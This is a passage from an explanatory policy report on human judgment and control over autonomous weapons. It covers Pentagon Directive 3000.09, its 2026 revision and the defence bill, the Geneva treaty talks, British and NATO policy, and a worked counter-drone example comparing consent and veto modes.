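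Testers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. The armed services must certify that operators are trained. They must also review the training periodically so that crews and commanders understand what the weapon can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it.

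The directive has no separate rule for lost communications, but its general rules cover much of the problem. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon must also let operators stop it when something fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications as failures. On a strict reading, a weapon that its crew can stop only by radio qualifies as operator-supervised only if it stops by itself when the link drops or can do little harm before someone regains control.

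A design team could be held to some of these duties much more easily than to others:

| Duty | How a tester could check it | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The console shows what the operator must do and what the system will do | Ask trained operators what each control does in each mode | Design team |
| The console shows the system's status | Disconnect the IFF equipment and see whether operators notice | Design team |
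| Operators can switch functions on and off | Time them during a simulated attack | Design team |
| The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks | Cut the link during an engagement | Design team |
| Operators understand the weapon's limits | Plant errors in a simulator | The service that trains them |
| The design allows appropriate human judgment | No agreed test | The officials who approve the weapon |

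The tests are my suggestions, and the directive sets no pass marks for them. It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. A team whose weapon fired at three friendly aircraft in 1,000 simulated raids could not tell from the directive whether three was too many, so the contract has to specify a limit.

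### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

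Many air-defence weapons are exempt from this. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base, vessel or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The targets must be *materiel* (equipment), but the exemption does not require the equipment to be unoccupied. It is therefore looser than the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow, which covers only objects with nobody inside.

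Other exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

An exempt weapon must still meet the requirements for consoles, testing and training. The programme must document why the exemption applies, and commanders may not use the weapon outside the exempt purposes without senior approval. For example, a base's interceptor battery that was exempted from review as a defensive weapon could not join an offensive sweep in automatic mode without that approval.

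The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the other duties still apply. According to a commentary by Basumallik et al., the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

 The defence act for 2024 also requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues note.

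### The 2026 revision and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must fit a policy of both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI systems reliable, robust and controllable.

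The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This is closer to supervision than to consent, and the memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The new directive may still keep the phrase, since the update must also respect the chain of command.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the public standard.

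A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline in a letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

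Congress could put some safeguards into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting a directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add more specific requirements:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, and to intervene or stop it.
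- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon counts bad shots that crews refused to take as near misses, the repository could supply evidence about them that accident reports lack. Records of how the system chose its targets would help investigators of accidents such as the Gettysburg's.

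The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to Liang. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. A House Armed Services subcommittee text included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

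The bill was still before Congress in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text printed on 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. One section of the text concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that physically destroy small drones. The Senate committee's provisions on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the act that the president signs.

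### Faster fielding and its price

The pressure to move quickly comes partly from drones over American bases. On 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, and officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

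The case for speed is serious because troops without a working defence can die while one is being tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, accepts that autonomy helps commanders process data and decide quickly. In its view, the strongest argument for autonomous weapons is the need to keep working when an enemy cuts communications.

But the group points out that people are least able to catch a mistake under these same conditions. It adds that software trained in one place can give wrong results with high confidence in another. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston might do badly in Germany. This is a good reason to keep the directive's requirement for a new review when a weapon's operating environment changes substantially.

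A delay for testing can be judged by comparing the losses it allows with the losses the tests prevent. Suppose a new counter-drone system would prevent losses of 10 units a month, so three more months of testing would allow losses of 30 units. If the tests have a 20% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause losses of 200 units, they prevent 40 units of losses on average, and the delay is worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, they prevent 20 units on average, which is less than the delay allows.

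The Pentagon may be able to avoid most of the losses from delay by fielding the system in stages. If consent mode alone prevents losses of 7 units a month, crews can start using it immediately while testing continues on automatic mode. The three months of testing then add only 9 units of losses, and even a 10% chance of finding the fault justifies them, provided the fault affects only automatic mode. Hegseth's "risk of inaction" records would cover the losses from waiting but not the losses from a missed fault. A repository of near misses would provide some of that missing information.

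Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences, so it would change little for a base under missile attack. Five seconds is also less than the seven an operator needed to check height, speed and IFF in the earlier example of an automatic gun. A legal minimum might still stop the worst designs, but manufacturers could come to treat five seconds as enough.

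In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own experience of friendly fire to argue for keeping people involved in lethal decisions. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his platoon to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks that AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a machine should not have made the decision.

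He argues mainly about ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace". That concession is reasonable for a closed missile range but harder to apply to the sky around a carrier recovering its jets, where the Gettysburg's crew could not tell friendly jets from missiles.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

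The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written those laws with automated targeting in mind.

On 21 November the conference agreed on a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will "elaborate" (work out the text of) an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners complained of two more years of delay.

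The experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but any country that dislikes the result can still refuse to make it binding. The outcome creates no new duties for design teams in 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The American directive instead requires "appropriate" judgment, which a commander may exercise entirely before the weapon starts selecting targets. The word "control" suggests that a person keeps some influence over the attack itself, although a government could argue that well-chosen limits on time and place provide such control.

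### Human involvement in British and NATO policy

British defence policy uses a third term, "involvement". It opposes creating or using weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" (quoted in Boardman and McNeish, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*). The policy goes further than the American directive in one respect, by rejecting a whole category of weapon. But involvement can take many forms, from writing the requirements to setting the rules of engagement, and "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate".

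Boardman and McNeish, of a British defence laboratory, also describe a NATO research team's attempt to make human control easier to assess. The team identified six dimensions of control: freedom to choose among the possible actions, ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree. For example, an operator with a working stop button and two seconds to use it would have considerable ability to change what the system does but very little time to decide.

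This is more useful to a designer than a single adjective because it shows what needs fixing. More warning time would help the operator who has two seconds, but a clearer explanation of the radar's weaknesses would not. However, the six dimensions do not establish how much of each is enough. Boardman and McNeish also accept that real-time supervision may be impossible when a weapon must react very quickly, and that control in advance may then be the only option.

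### One counter-drone system in two modes

Suppose a company offers an airbase a battery of interceptor drones. In consent mode, an interceptor launches only after an operator approves its target. In veto mode, the console alerts the operator to a target, and the interceptor launches 10 seconds later unless the operator presses stop.

If the battery had only consent mode, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. Adding veto mode makes the whole battery an autonomous weapon system, though it can still skip the review if it meets the conditions for supervised defence of an occupied base. A lone drone hovering beyond the fence and taking photographs fits those conditions poorly, because it is neither a time-critical attack nor part of a saturation attack. The crew's orders should therefore reserve veto mode for attacks.

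| | Consent mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | No launch | Launch after 10 seconds |
| Senior review | Not needed if this is the only mode | Needed unless an exemption applies |
| What the console must make clear | Approval will launch an interceptor | Silence will launch an interceptor |
| If the link to the console fails | No approval can arrive, so nothing launches | Launches should stop unless someone else can still stop them |
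| Under the Senate committee's bill | Keep records of how the system chose each target | Keep the same records, and provide a way to stop and return to manual control |
| Under British policy | The operator's involvement must be meaningful, so routine approval may not be enough | Earlier decisions about place, time and targets must supply more of the involvement |

If every launch stopped when the radio link failed, an enemy could disable veto mode by jamming the link. A stop button wired directly to the launchers, with a trained person beside it, would keep the battery under supervision without the link.

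The 10-second countdown works for one drone, because the seven-second check leaves three seconds to spare. If five drones appear together and start five countdowns at once, the operator finishes the first check at 7 seconds but would not finish the second until 14, so four interceptors launch without a completed check. The exemption for saturation attacks therefore depends on human supervision when one person is least able to provide it.

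A better console would start each countdown when the operator opens that track. An operator who checked the five drones in order would finish at second 35. If the latest decision time is second 85, as in the earlier example, that leaves 50 seconds for doubtful tracks or a call to the patrol. The commander would still have to decide in advance what happens to a track that nobody opens before its deadline.

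Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for a veto, so both consoles might pass. A service that wants the better console should specify in the contract how many simultaneous targets an operator must be able to check, and test the battery with that many targets.
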